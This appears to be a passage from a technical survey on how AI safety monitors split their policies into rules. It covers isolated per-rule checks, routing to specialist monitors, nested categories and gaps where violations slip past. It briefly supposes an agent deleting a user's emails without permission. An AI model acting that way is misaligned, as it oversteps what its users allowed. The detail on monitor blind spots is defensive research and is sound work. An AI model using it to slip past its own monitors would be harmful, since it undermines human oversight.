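A rough calculation suggests that length alone could explain much of the fall in GPT-5.5's score. If the model's errors were independent from one rule to the next, an exact match of 54.0% on 16.1 rules would mean about 96.2% accuracy on each rule. The same accuracy on 28.7 rules would give an exact match of 33%, slightly below the 35.3% that the model achieved, so the links would have done no harm. However, a chatbot can't break a condition, because a condition only changes the verdict on another rule. The linked policies have about 21.7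 rules that a chatbot can break, which would give an exact match of 44%. Length would then explain a bit more than half of the fall.

Neither figure is very trustworthy, because errors don't fall evenly across rules. Distractors make up half of the independent rules but, for many models, less than a tenth of the errors, so a policy can gain many irrelevant rules with few added errors. On the linked policies, exceptions become the main source of errors for most models. In a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on exceptions, the most common fault (43%) was applying an exception whose conditions weren't met. This suggests that links between rules are difficult in themselves, but a longer list of difficult independent rules would also have led to more errors. Separating these two explanations would require testing independent policies with about 29 rules, half of them decisive.

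The invented framework is a clearer case. It adds only four rules per policy, which would lower the expected score to 28% by the first calculation, but GPT-5.5 scored 12.9%.

An exception and the rule it waives are mutually exclusive. If the boss is pushing for the project, the chatbot can break only the exception; otherwise, it can break only the rule on database fields. Making a whole policy exclusive by subtraction creates many such pairs, so the errors on exceptions suggest that subtraction makes a monitor's job harder. This evidence is weak because the exceptions depend on circumstances such as a boss's orders, not on whether the reply broke another rule.

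### A separate question for each rule

Zhang and colleagues also tested the second method, asking each monitor about one rule at a time and combining the answers into a set. They compared the methods using their lenient score, the rule-matching rate, which averages four levels of strictness. For a conversation with six broken rules, two levels require an exact match, and the other two allow up to one wrongly listed rule and one missed rule.

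| Rule-matching rate | Independent | Linked | Invented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |

With separate questions, the open model's average more than doubles, from 23.6% to 52.4%, and nearly catches up with GPT-5.5 on this measure. This is weaker evidence for separate questions than it appears, because the researchers had organised the relevant context in advance. When the monitor judged the rule on database fields, for example, it didn't have to search 30 rules for the exception about bosses. About 90% of the open model's gain came from the linked and invented policies, where this help mattered.

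The independent policies give a cleaner comparison because they contain no links between rules. With these already simple rules, asking about each one separately raised the score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 8.5 points and that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by 2.6, but lowered the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, by 6.2.

It isn't clear why. Reading similar rules side by side may help GPT-5.5 understand what each is for. For example, the smart-home policy has one rule against providing code for storing recordings without consent and another against providing code without advising the user to consult a professional. A model may also be more likely to report a violation when asked about a single rule. Refusals could explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases with the whole policy but only 2.1% with single rules, and the scores leave refusals out.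 If the refused cases were unusually hard, the single-rule score would look worse than it should. But if refusals were spread evenly over the levels, they could account for at most about four of the six points.

GPT-5.5 did better on linked rules than on independent ones when the context was organised. Much of the difficulty with a long policy is apparently finding which exception belongs to which rule, and models do reasonably well once the related rules and exceptions are grouped together. Capable models can do some of this sorting themselves. When Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole policy inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps, its rule-matching rate on a subset of 900 cases rose from 52.6% to 62.0% for linked policies but only from 74.2% to 75.5% for independent ones. GPT-5.5 showed much the same pattern when given extra reasoning time.

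Some monitors still do poorly when asked about each rule separately. DynaGuard-8B, which developers can also configure with their own rules, found the exact set for only 6.5% of the independent policies, and ShieldLM-14B found it for none.

OpenAI ran a related test with several whole policies in one prompt, counting an answer as correct only if the model gave the right verdict under every policy. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right 46.3% of the time, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal monitor, 52.2%. OpenAI also observed that accuracy drops as policies are added. Some of the drop is arithmetic, as with exact match over more rules, because each added policy is another verdict the model can get wrong. Showing that the policies interfere with each other would require measuring accuracy on a single policy as others are added.

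### Keeping rules apart inside one prompt

Asking 30 separate questions about a reply means processing the same reply 30 times. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, called the Rule Isolation Mask. SingGuard is a text and image monitor developed by the Chinese company Ant Group.

The mask is meant to stop rules from interfering with each other. A language model builds its representation of each token partly through attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens. In an ordinary prompt with 30 rules, the tokens of the rule on threats draw on all the rules before it, and the answer's tokens can draw on every rule in the list. Bai and colleagues report that this dilutes the evidence for the relevant rule and leads the model to miss violations.

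An attention mask specifies which tokens can draw on which. The method puts the content first, as a shared prefix *P*, and then adds each rule $R_i$ followed by a space for its verdict $O_i$:

$$[P;\ R_1;\ O_1;\ R_2;\ O_2;\ \dots;\ R_N;\ O_N]$$

A token at position *j* in one of the rule branches may draw on a token at position *k* only if

$$k \in P \quad\text{or}\quad \big(j, k \in R_i \cup O_i \text{ for the same } i, \text{ and } k \le j\big)$$

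The calculation for each rule and its verdict can therefore use the reply, but not any other rule or verdict. The method also numbers the positions in each branch as if that rule came directly after the reply. Apart from rounding, the calculation in each branch is then the same as for a prompt containing the reply and that one rule, so the order of the rules doesn't affect any verdict.

The masked prompt takes less computation because the model processes the reply only once. With a reply of 1,000 tokens and 30 rules of 100 tokens each, separate prompts contain 33,000 tokens in total and the masked prompt contains 4,000. In a test with 30 rules on text and images, the smallest SingGuard model ran more than five times faster with the mask. The gain is larger for longer content because the shared part is larger.

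The evidence on accuracy is much thinner, because Bai and colleagues publish no accuracy figures for either of their claims. They call the speed-up "near-lossless" compared with separate prompts, which is plausible given how the mask works. They also say that separate checks are more reliable than one joint prompt, which is the claim that matters to someone drafting a policy.

SingGuard's slow mode takes rules one by one in a different way, writing out a verdict on each rule in turn while all the rules stay visible. On a test where the policy changes from case to case, the slow mode was right 74.2% of the time and the fast mode 72.0%. The slow mode took about 17 times as long, at 7.28 seconds per case compared with 0.43. No policy in that test had more than five rules, so there was little opportunity for interference between rules to appear.

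*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a similar mask, which the model uses both during training and at run time. The mask separates the questions from each other and the answer options within each question. The paper mentions an earlier multiple-choice model that isolated its options in this way. Usually only one option is right, so the earlier model shows that a model can read even mutually exclusive alternatives in isolation. The system applies the exclusivity later, when it compares the options' scores and picks one.

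### Sending text to specialist monitors

A developer can also separate rules by training a different model for each group of harms. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* because they suspected that one model has difficulty learning very different boundaries at once. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks an important rule without producing any text that a conventional content monitor would recognise as harmful.

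They first combined 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets. After matching up the categories they had 19, and they then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. Even so, 35% of the unsafe examples still belonged to more than one category. This is another estimate of *q*, the share of violations that break several rules, and it comes from prompts and conversations with AI systems, which are closer to a monitor's real work than tweets. It is near the top of the 13% to 40% range from X-Sensitive. Merging the categories that overlap most evidently doesn't get a drafter close to exclusive ones. (Three language models agreed on the complete labels for 20,133 of the examples. People had to settle the other 38%.)

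The RouteGuard system has a router and five experts, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router reads the text and selects the experts to check it. Each selected expert outputs a list of violations in its own area, or "none", and the system combines the lists. If the router selects no expert, the system treats the text as safe.

This arrangement has one of the advantages people hope to get from exclusive rules, because each category belongs to exactly one expert and it's clear which model to repair when the system misses something in that category. But violations can still overlap, since the router may send one text to several experts. For example, a text like the address reply could go to both the physical harm expert and the social risks expert.

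The benefit was small on data similar to the training set. The table compares the largest version of RouteGuard with single models that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. This version of RouteGuard uses an 8-billion-parameter router and five much smaller experts. The category score is the F-measure averaged over the 15 categories.

| | Correct safe/unsafe verdict | F-measure for "unsafe" | Category score |
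|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data: RouteGuard | 89.2% | 91.5 | 71.0 |
| Familiar data: Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| New sources: RouteGuard | 87.1% | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| New sources: Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.5% | 36.9 | 19.2 |
| New sources: LlamaGuard3-8B | 84.8% | 66.1 | 28.9 |

A half-point difference in the category score could easily be noise. On sources held out of training, RouteGuard did far better than Qwen3Guard, the model family it was built from. Its lead over the fine-tuned LlamaGuard3 was much smaller, and almost zero on the F-measure for "unsafe". The single model's weakness on new data may therefore be due more to Qwen3Guard than to single models in general.

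The experts did better in some areas. A small expert on agent safety scored 94.4 on its own categories, while a single model of the same size scored 80.6. But on non-violent misconduct, the single model was about a point ahead. This makes some sense if specialisation helps most with rules unlike the rest of the policy.

The system's accuracy depends heavily on the router choosing the right expert. When Mo and colleagues kept the same experts but replaced the router with one of four conventional designs, the F-measure for "unsafe" on familiar data fell from 91.5 to between 71 and 82. An expert can't catch a violation in text it never receives. If the router sends 95% of harmful replies to the right expert and the expert catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%, and even a perfect expert couldn't raise that above 95%. The worst routing mistake is to choose no expert, because then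 nothing else checks the text. The router is in effect a second monitor that has to judge every kind of harm together, which the design was supposed to avoid.

Whether separate areas are worth having also depends on how good the router is. In another test, the team replaced the specialists with five copies of a monitor, each trained on all the categories. With a small router, consulting two of these generalists gave a slightly better category score than using the specialists, but with a larger router the specialists scored higher.

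An operator may still find the design useful for maintenance. The researchers added the five areas one at a time, training a new expert for each and leaving the old ones unchanged, and RouteGuard kept most of its accuracy. Single models fine-tuned on each new area in turn got worse at naming categories. But the router received a 20% sample from all the areas at every step, and the single models apparently did not, so the comparison unfairly favors RouteGuard.

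### Rules that change other rules

Many sentences in real policies don't describe something an output can do wrong, although checking each rule separately assumes that they do. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks public moderation policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules of three types. Content rules concern something visible in the post, context rules concern the setting, such as an audience of children, and justification rules concern the purpose, such as raising awareness of violence.

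In a policy on home addresses, "do not reveal a private person's address" would be a content rule, "apply a stricter standard on services for children" would be a context rule, and "addresses are allowed for serving court papers" would be a justification rule. Nobody can violate the justification rule. If a drafter gives it a separate check, the result is of no use until someone combines it with the content rule.

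Lu and colleagues also labelled 92 relations between the rules. One rule may shift the threshold of another, override it, or act as a gate that decides whether it applies at all. In the remaining relation, the two rules are independent. The team then wrote tests around 2,166 cases, each a picture with text, and gave them to ten models and two human experts. These are F-measures averaged over the possible answers:

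| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules the case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| How the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| The outcome once the missing context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |

Models scored higher on content rules than on the other types. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on content, 71.9 on context and 67.4 on justification. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for image safety, had the highest content score, 83.7, but scored only 35.9 on justification. It scored 4.7 on relations between rules, whereas a general-purpose model of similar size scored 25.6. Safety training seems to have taught it to recognise harmful material but not how the rules in a policy relate to each other.

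Six of the seven smaller models scored zero at identifying pairs of independent rules, which don't affect each other, and the three largest models scored only about 50. A monitor that reads a whole policy at once may therefore infer connections between rules that the drafter never intended. Checking each rule separately would remove that risk.

A drafter usually knows which exception belongs to which rule, so there is little reason to leave the monitor to infer it. Results on how to provide that information are mixed. When Lu and colleagues added the full list of rules and relations to the prompt, scores for judging whether a case could be decided changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. In SafePyramid, models gained much more from context organised around a single rule. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it seems better to put an exception beside its rule, in the same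 isolated check, than to give the model a longer document that explains everything.

None of the four relations in *RuleSafe-VL* is mutual exclusion. Override comes closest, but it sets which of two applicable rules takes precedence. Lu's team chose the relations because they recurred in the policies they studied, so exclusive rules may be uncommon in real moderation policies. But annotators could choose only from these four relations, so they couldn't have recorded any exclusive pairs they found.

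### Isolated checks and exclusive definitions

The results favour isolated checks for smaller monitors, and for policies with many exceptions if each check includes the relevant exceptions. The case is weaker for the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 scored lower on independent rules. But none of these comparisons tests mutually exclusive rules. SafePyramid changed how the monitor read the definitions but kept the definitions themselves the same, and they overlapped. RouteGuard's categories also overlap.

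Exclusive definitions may fit badly with isolated checks, because a rule made exclusive by subtracting the earlier rules can't be checked without them. With 16 such rules, each check would have to include its own rule and all the earlier ones, for a total of 136 rule texts. It is far simpler to check 16 overlapping rules in isolation and apply the precedence order to the results with a few lines of code. The same approach would work with PAM, which gives a separate output for each rule. The operator still gets one label per reply, and the log can keep the others.

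A precedence order would also let the operator stop checking a reply at the first violation, but in practice this would save very few checks. If 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, the other 99,900 still have to go through every check.

To test exclusive definitions directly, researchers could rewrite SafePyramid's independent policies under a precedence order and run both versions with both methods. Exact-match scores for the two versions would not be comparable, because in the exclusive version the monitor only has to identify the first broken rule in the order. If 5.5 of 16.1 rules are broken and their positions are random, that rule comes between second and third on average. A monitor with the 96.2% accuracy per rule estimated earlier would identify it correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 54% for the full set. Exact match would rise by 36 points although the monitor hadn't improved.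 The fair comparison is again the share of harmful outputs caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

For isolated checks too, that rate is the largest gap in the evidence. Every SafePyramid conversation contains some problematic behaviour by design, so the benchmark can't show how often a monitor would flag harmless ones. False alarms add up across separate checks, as in the earlier example of 15 detectors, so an operator should measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic before switching from one joint verdict to 30 isolated ones.

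## How released monitors divide their policies

The documentation for a released monitor usually explains how its builders divided its policy, and sometimes why. It is good evidence of what they chose but much weaker evidence that they chose well, because builders seldom train a second monitor on the same policy divided another way. Builders also borrow from each other, so a feature that several systems share may come from a single decision. Meta based the categories of its Llama Guard monitors on the MLCommons hazard list, and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) drew on thirteen earlier works, some of them OpenAI's, for the list of harms in its benchmark of monitors.

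### Overlapping categories at OpenAI, Hive and Meta

In 2022, Markov and colleagues divided undesired content into five topics: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They graded the first three by severity. Violence, for example, ranged from neutral depictions, which their policy allowed, to threats and then to extremely graphic violence. Their model predicted eight categories: the five topics, plus the most severe grade of each of the three graded topics. A text could fall under several topics at once.

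The current taxonomy in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, has 13 categories. Six are broad: harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are subcategories of these, such as "harassment/threatening" and "sexual/minors". Some subcategories distinguish kinds of content rather than degrees of severity. Self-harm now has one for people who say they intend to hurt themselves and another for instructions, and a single text can fit both. The model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag.

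OpenAI's definitions only partly separate hate from harassment. Hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment and not as hate. But harassment covers harassing language towards "any target", so abuse aimed at a religious group fits both definitions.

A subcategory can also score higher than the category that contains it. In the guide's sample output for a frame from a war film, threatening harassment scores 0.0022 and harassment only 0.0012, although all threatening harassment is harassment by definition. The reversal is harmless at such low scores, but a developer who needs consistent logs can remove it by raising each category's score to at least the highest score among its subcategories.

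OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives test results for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same measure as the average precision used in the experiments on toxic text.

| Broad category | Score | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening: 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening: 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent: 0.725 |
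| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent: 0.826; instructions: 0.673 |
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Minors: 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic: 0.822 |

Every subcategory scores lower than its parent category. Rarity probably explains part of the gap, since a random ranking's score equals the category's share of the test set, and a subcategory can't be more common than its parent. But because the categories are nested, the harassment flag can still catch a harassing message when the model misses the threat in it. If OpenAI had instead split harassment into two exclusive categories, "threatening" and "not threatening", a model that couldn't distinguish the two in a given message would have divided its probability between them.

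Hive's *Text Moderation* describes a commercial service with a similar arrangement. The classifier has a separate output, or "head", for each subject, and each head scores text independently. Some heads, including those for hate, violence and bullying, give a severity from 0 to 3. Others, such as spam, give only a 3 if the content is present or a 0 if it is not. A message that scores highly in several classes meets the definition of each.

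Hive tells customers to expect overlap, especially between bullying, hate and violence. Under its published definitions, a message urging a named classmate to kill herself is level 3 for bullying, level 3 for self-harm and level 2 for violence, and Hive's school-safety classifier may also flag it. A customer who sorts incidents by their highest number is comparing scores from different scales. Hive's exclusions also apply in only one direction, like OpenAI's rule about chess players. Hive excludes threats against other people from self-harm but counts encouraging self-harm as violence.

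The clearest exclusive labels in these two systems are grades within one subject, where the theory suggested exclusivity would fit. Grades are still hard to apply, as the Bengali annotation study found. In Hive's definitions, "I will do X" is a level 3 threat and "I might do X" is level 2, so an annotator has to judge how seriously someone meant a single word.

Llama Guard 4, the version that Waibl and colleagues tested, has a flat list of 14 categories. It first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and then, if the text is unsafe, names the categories it violates. Because the verdict comes first, uncertainty about whether a text is hate or defamation doesn't lower the probability of "unsafe". The MLCommons list in *AILuminate* has 12 hazards. Meta adds elections, which MLCommons puts under specialised advice, and the abuse of tools that run code.

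### HaloGuard's hierarchy

*HaloGuard 1.0*, the prompt monitor from July 2026, has by far the most finely divided policy of these systems. The developers use a different number of divisions at each stage:

| Level | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files | 46 | Set out what to block and what to allow |
| Categories | 490 | Group the subcategories |
| Subcategories | 2,940 | Generate training examples and track coverage |
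| Combined labels | 75 | Serve as the model's target in training |
| Verdicts | 2 | Give the final decision, safe or unsafe |

Many of the 2,940 subcategories describe harmless content. Seventeen of the files cover ordinary harmless subjects, such as programming and daily life, and account for 524 subcategories. The other 29 files each describe a harm and the legitimate content closest to it. In the paper's sample policy on violence, 17 subcategories cover harmful content and 15 cover harmless content.

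The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the project behind the monitor that estimates harm at every token. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for restricted and permitted content, and had language models generate training examples from it. HaloGuard describes that constitution as narrow and aimed at jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an AI system into ignoring its safety training. HaloGuard covers a wide range of harms and divides the harmless examples into two groups instead of keeping them in one pool. It is also an open model, but Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers. Waibl and colleagues left those classifiers out of their benchmark because other developers can't install them in their own systems.

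Both projects separate the rules they use to generate data from the monitor's final output. A developer can therefore use thousands of narrow rules to write examples and still train a monitor that returns one verdict. Overlap between the rules then does little harm, because an example that fits two of them is unsafe under both.

The HaloGuard team give four reasons for dividing the policy so finely. First, it improves coverage, because a language model given a broad instruction, such as "write requests about arson", tends to repeat a few typical examples, and narrower instructions force it to vary them. Second, a narrow harm has an identifiable harmless counterpart, which a broad one lacks. Third, the team can mix the data differently for each kind of harm. Chemical weapons get few harmless examples near the boundary, while self-harm gets many, because people often write about it when they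 need support. Fourth, when the monitor fails, the developers can trace the failure to a subcategory and generate more data there, and an operator can map the small categories onto its own policy.

They also name three risks. The first is that some subcategories may have too few examples, so the team sets a target for each and repeats examples from those that have too few. The 1.26 million records average about 430 per subcategory, though many are translations or re-encoded versions of the same prompt. The second is that the boundaries may be inconsistent, so each harmful subcategory comes with a list of the legitimate uses that people could mistake for it. The third is noisy labels, which the team limits by keeping the underlying label binary and having a model check each record.

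These precautions deal with the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. The lists of legitimate uses help a labeller tell arson from fire investigation, but they don't settle whether a prompt for something like the address reply belongs under privacy or harassment. That choice matters less with a binary label, because the prompt is "unsafe" either way. Ji and colleagues, whose 19 harm categories had to stand on their own, had much more trouble with the boundaries between neighbouring harms.

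### Paired safe examples

HaloGuard's developers use the small subcategories mainly to build pairs. For each harmful subcategory, they write a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. For example, the subcategory on choosing an accelerant for arson shares the terms "pour pattern" and "ignition point" with forensic reports. The monitor would learn to block those terms if they appeared only in harmful training prompts, so the data includes both kinds of prompt to make it learn the difference in intent.

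Each counterpart takes one of nine angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic, and refers to four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or incidents. The software that assembles the dataset treats a missing counterpart as an error and puts both halves of a pair, with all their translations and variants, in the same data split. Otherwise the monitor could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its counterpart, and its score would partly reflect memorization of the topic.

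Pairing doesn't require the harms to be mutually exclusive. It would work equally well if arson overlapped with terrorism, as long as each had its own legitimate counterparts. The rules do need to be narrow, like "do not help someone choose an accelerant", because a broad rule like "do not help with violence" has no single harmless counterpart.

### One label in training, several in use

The finished HaloGuard model can name several categories, but the paper reports results only for the binary verdict, so it isn't known how often the model names a second category or how often it is right to do so. Since each training example has only one primary label, the experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that the model will usually name only one.

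The paper doesn't specify the exact format of its labels, so it is unclear whether using a single label also makes the safe/unsafe verdict less reliable. Each label has its own threshold. If the model writes "unsafe" before the category, as in Llama Guard, the probability of "unsafe" includes the probabilities of all the harmful labels. If it writes the category first, a prompt that is equally about fraud and hacking could split the probability between those two labels and fall below both thresholds.

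The smaller version of the monitor averaged an F-measure of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. The developers didn't train a version with a coarser constitution, so it's unclear whether the fine division caused the improvement. The larger version had its biggest leads over its rivals on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.3 points), and the developers had used the training portions of both datasets as style examples for their synthetic prompts. On a multilingual benchmark, the larger version led the best rival by less than a point, and the smaller version trailed that rival by one point.

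A long list of harms doesn't guarantee that a monitor works well in every language, either. The smaller version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in a group of South Asian languages, which the developers attribute to limited safety data in those languages.

They also reviewed 1,420 cases in which the monitor disagreed with an English benchmark. They judged that the benchmark was wrong in 731 (51.5%) and the monitor in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided. The benchmark was wrong 77% of the time when the monitor had passed a prompt that the benchmark called harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men", but only 3% of the time when the monitor had flagged a prompt that the benchmark called safe. After these corrections, the smaller version's rate of missed harms fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

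The developers call the corrected figures conservative, but the review could only improve the score. If the benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful and the monitor flags it too, the case counts as a success and nobody reviews it. The reviewers also applied HaloGuard's own constitution, so some of the 731 "mislabels" are differences between two policies. Even so, few policies would forbid the joke about men, and the review shows that a monitor can lose points on a test set for applying its own rules correctly.

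### Exclusivity by order of listing

Some drafters make categories exclusive by referring to the rest of the list. Waibl and colleagues wanted a balanced test set with 100 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, so each prompt needed a single category. Their category "Illegal Activities" covers "Trafficking, financial crimes, and other unlawful acts not covered above", which excludes unlawful acts that belong to categories earlier in the list.

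But the list is alphabetical, and five categories come after this one: Integrity & Quality, Physical Harm, Privacy, Self-Harm and Sexual Content. Read literally, unlawful acts "not covered above" include assault, because Physical Harm is further down, so assault belongs to both categories. Renaming the category "Unlawful Activities" would move it to the end of the list and take assault out of it. Waibl and colleagues presumably meant "not covered elsewhere", and most human readers will take it that way. A drafter who gives such a list to a model should probably name the excluded categories.

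The slip matters little in this benchmark, which mainly measures whether monitors can tell harmful text from harmless text. It would matter more to someone comparing detection rates for illegal activities and physical harm.

Waibl's team also ran one of the few tests of whether seeing the categories helps a monitor. They asked four general-purpose models to classify the same 1,400 prompts as harmful or benign, using three versions of the instructions. The short version asked only for a verdict, the longer one described a moderator's task, and the third added the list of 11 categories to the longer one.

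| Accuracy | Short | Longer | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Three of the four models did worse with the categories than with the short instruction, but those two prompts also differ in other ways. In the fairer comparison, between the second and third columns, the list helped two models, hurt one and made no difference to the other. Each figure comes from a single run, and the test set leaves out borderline cases, where definitions should help most. The result is still a reason to doubt that a monitor needs a list of harms to reach a verdict, rather than to explain one.

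### Precedence in practice

A precedence order gives the operator one action per reply without exclusive definitions. If every rule *r* has a severity *s(r)*, the operator acts on the most severe rule in the set *V* of violated rules:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in V} s(r)$$

If *V* is empty, the reply passes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard guide, which recommends such a ranking, suggests an output format with one field for a single policy category and another for a list of rule numbers. In its example, a comparison of a protected group to animals falls under category H2.f, and the list contains both H2.d and H2.f. The category can determine the action, and the list records the other violation for auditors.

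The guide's sample spam policy shows how the ranking works. Repeating "JOIN NOW" is high-risk spam, and asking for a password under a false pretext is malicious spam. A message that does both breaks two rules, and the operator should apply the more severe one by blocking the message and escalating the case. The definition of repetitive posting therefore doesn't need to exclude phishing.

A precedence order can also have gaps. The spam policy has levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the model is supposed to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. An unclear case at level 2 would then go to level 1, which doesn't exist. And when a reply is at the highest level of two policies, severity can't break the tie, so the operator needs a second criterion, which could simply be the order of the list.

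Some replies call for more than one action. For the address reply, the operator may want to remove the address from its logs and also have someone assess the danger to the former colleague. If threats outrank privacy and the monitor reports only the highest-ranked violation, the address stays in the logs. *SingGuard* has this limitation because it returns only one triggered rule, even when it has checked every rule in turn.

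OpenAI also gives length as a reason to divide a policy. Its early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, so an operator with a long policy may do better to split it into short ones and run them separately, even if the short ones overlap.

### Automatic splitting

Some tools divide the policy for the operator. Optimizely's *Input guardrails overview* describes one for Opal, an AI assistant for marketing staff. An administrator writes a rule in ordinary language, and the software breaks it into "atomic policies", generates training examples and builds a classifier. Like HaloGuard, the tool screens users' requests but not the assistant's replies.

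Opal trains a classifier for each atomic policy and allows at most five atomic policies per rule. If a rule needs more, training fails and the administrator has to narrow it. One of Optimizely's example rules restricts an assistant to marketing by blocking eight subjects, from engineering roadmaps to legal matters, so the software must be able to merge related subjects for this example to work. Optimizely doesn't explain the limit of five, but one benefit is that it restricts the build-up of false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate used in the earlier example, five independent classifiers would together flag 4.9% of safe messages.

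The parts can overlap. A template for filtering off-topic questions lists weather, sports scores, trivia and recipes, and adds "any topic unrelated to business operations", which includes all the others. Opal blocks a message when any input violates a policy, according to Optimizely's *Assign an input guardrail to a specialized agent*, so the overlap doesn't affect the outcome.

However, overlap could cause problems in training. Optimizely's *Create and train an input guardrail* explains that an administrator who adds an example of a blocked message must also select the "Rule aspect" it violates. Suppose the rule forbids medical and legal advice, and the example is "Can I sue my doctor over this diagnosis?" The administrator apparently has to choose one aspect. The instructions don't specify whether the software then leaves the message out of the other classifier's data, which would avoid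 the "assume negative" problem, or counts it as a "no" for that classifier, which would bring the problem back.

The administrator can at least correct the balance by hand, because each atomic policy has its own sensitivity setting (low, medium or high) and changing it doesn't require retraining. If a single classifier covered the whole rule, making it more lenient about legal questions would also make it more lenient about medical ones.

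### The systems compared

The table includes two benchmarks, *AILuminate* and *BELLS-O*, because their lists of harms serve the same purpose as a monitor's.

| System | Categories | Labels per output | Treatment of overlap | Residual category | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 13, of which 7 are nested | A flag and a score for each category | Several flags allowed | None | One overall flag; the developer chooses the action |
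| Hive | One head per subject, many with grades | A level from each head | Several heads may fire | None | The customer chooses the levels that matter |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | A verdict, then the violated categories | Several categories allowed | None | Safe or unsafe |
| *AILuminate* | 12 | One hazard per test prompt | A response may fail under several | None | Acceptable or not |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | None in the output | One estimate of harm, updated at each token | Does not arise | None in the output | Continue or stop the reply |
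| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 75 labels from 46 policy files | One in training, possibly several in use | Several categories allowed in use | A general catch-all for harm | Safe or unsafe |
| *BELLS-O* | 11, plus benign | One per test item | "Not covered above" | Part of Illegal Activities | Harmful or benign |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Set by the operator | One category and a list of rules, in one suggested format | Precedence order | Set by the operator | Set by the operator |
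| Optimizely | Up to 5 per rule | One decision per atomic policy | Any violation is enough | Set by the operator | Block or allow |

Most of the single labels in these systems are on prepared data: HaloGuard's training examples, Optimizely's blocked examples and the test items in the two benchmarks. Single labels are most useful there because a developer who wants a hundred examples of each harm has to decide which harm each example counts toward. None of the monitors in the table depends on mutually exclusive definitions for its final decision.

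Of the seven systems whose categories the operator doesn't write, only HaloGuard and *BELLS-O* have a category for harms that fit none of the others, and the one in *BELLS-O* covers only illegal harms.

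## Records of harms that no rule covered

Without a category for other harms, a monitor depends on its named rules, and a harmful reply can get past them in three ways. The policy may have a missing rule, meaning that it doesn't mention the harm at all. It may have a boundary gap, where two rules each exclude the harm because the other was meant to cover it. Or there may be a training gap, where a rule covers the harm but the monitor saw too few examples in training to recognise it. A drafter can fix a missing rule or a boundary gap by rewriting the policy, but not a training gap.

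### How exclusive rules can open a boundary gap

Suppose a policy has two overlapping rules, "do not reveal a private person's home address" and "do not make threats". A reply that reveals such an address and makes a threat breaks both. The operator then asks the team in charge of each rule to make the rules exclusive. The privacy team adds "unless the reply also makes a threat", expecting the threat team to handle those cases. The threat team adds "unless the reply also reveals an address", expecting the privacy team to handle them. Each edit is reasonable on its own, but together they permit the reply, because it no longer breaks either rule.

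If *A* is the set of replies that reveal an address and *B* the set that make a threat, the new rules cover

$$(A \setminus B) \cup (B \setminus A)$$

which is everything the old rules covered except the overlap. If a quarter of the violating replies broke both rules, the new policy permits that quarter. Subtracting in a fixed order doesn't change coverage, as shown earlier, because only the later rule gives up any cases. The gap opens when both rules give up the same cases, which is an easy mistake when different people own them.

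A gap can also open between two rules that rely on different lists. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test set of text in Singlish (a Singaporean creole based on English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its "hateful" category covers attacks based on eight traits, such as race and religion, that Singapore's constitution or employment guidelines protect. Sexuality isn't one of them. The "insults" category covers attacks on any other attribute, and the labelling instructions state twice that abuse about sexuality belongs there. If the drafters had limited "insults" to looks, intelligence and lifestyle, a slur about someone's sexuality would have fit neither category.

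### What the category lists leave out

Chua and colleagues tested 13 monitors, 11 of which have their own category lists, and matched those lists to RabakBench's six categories. The table shows which of the six have no match.

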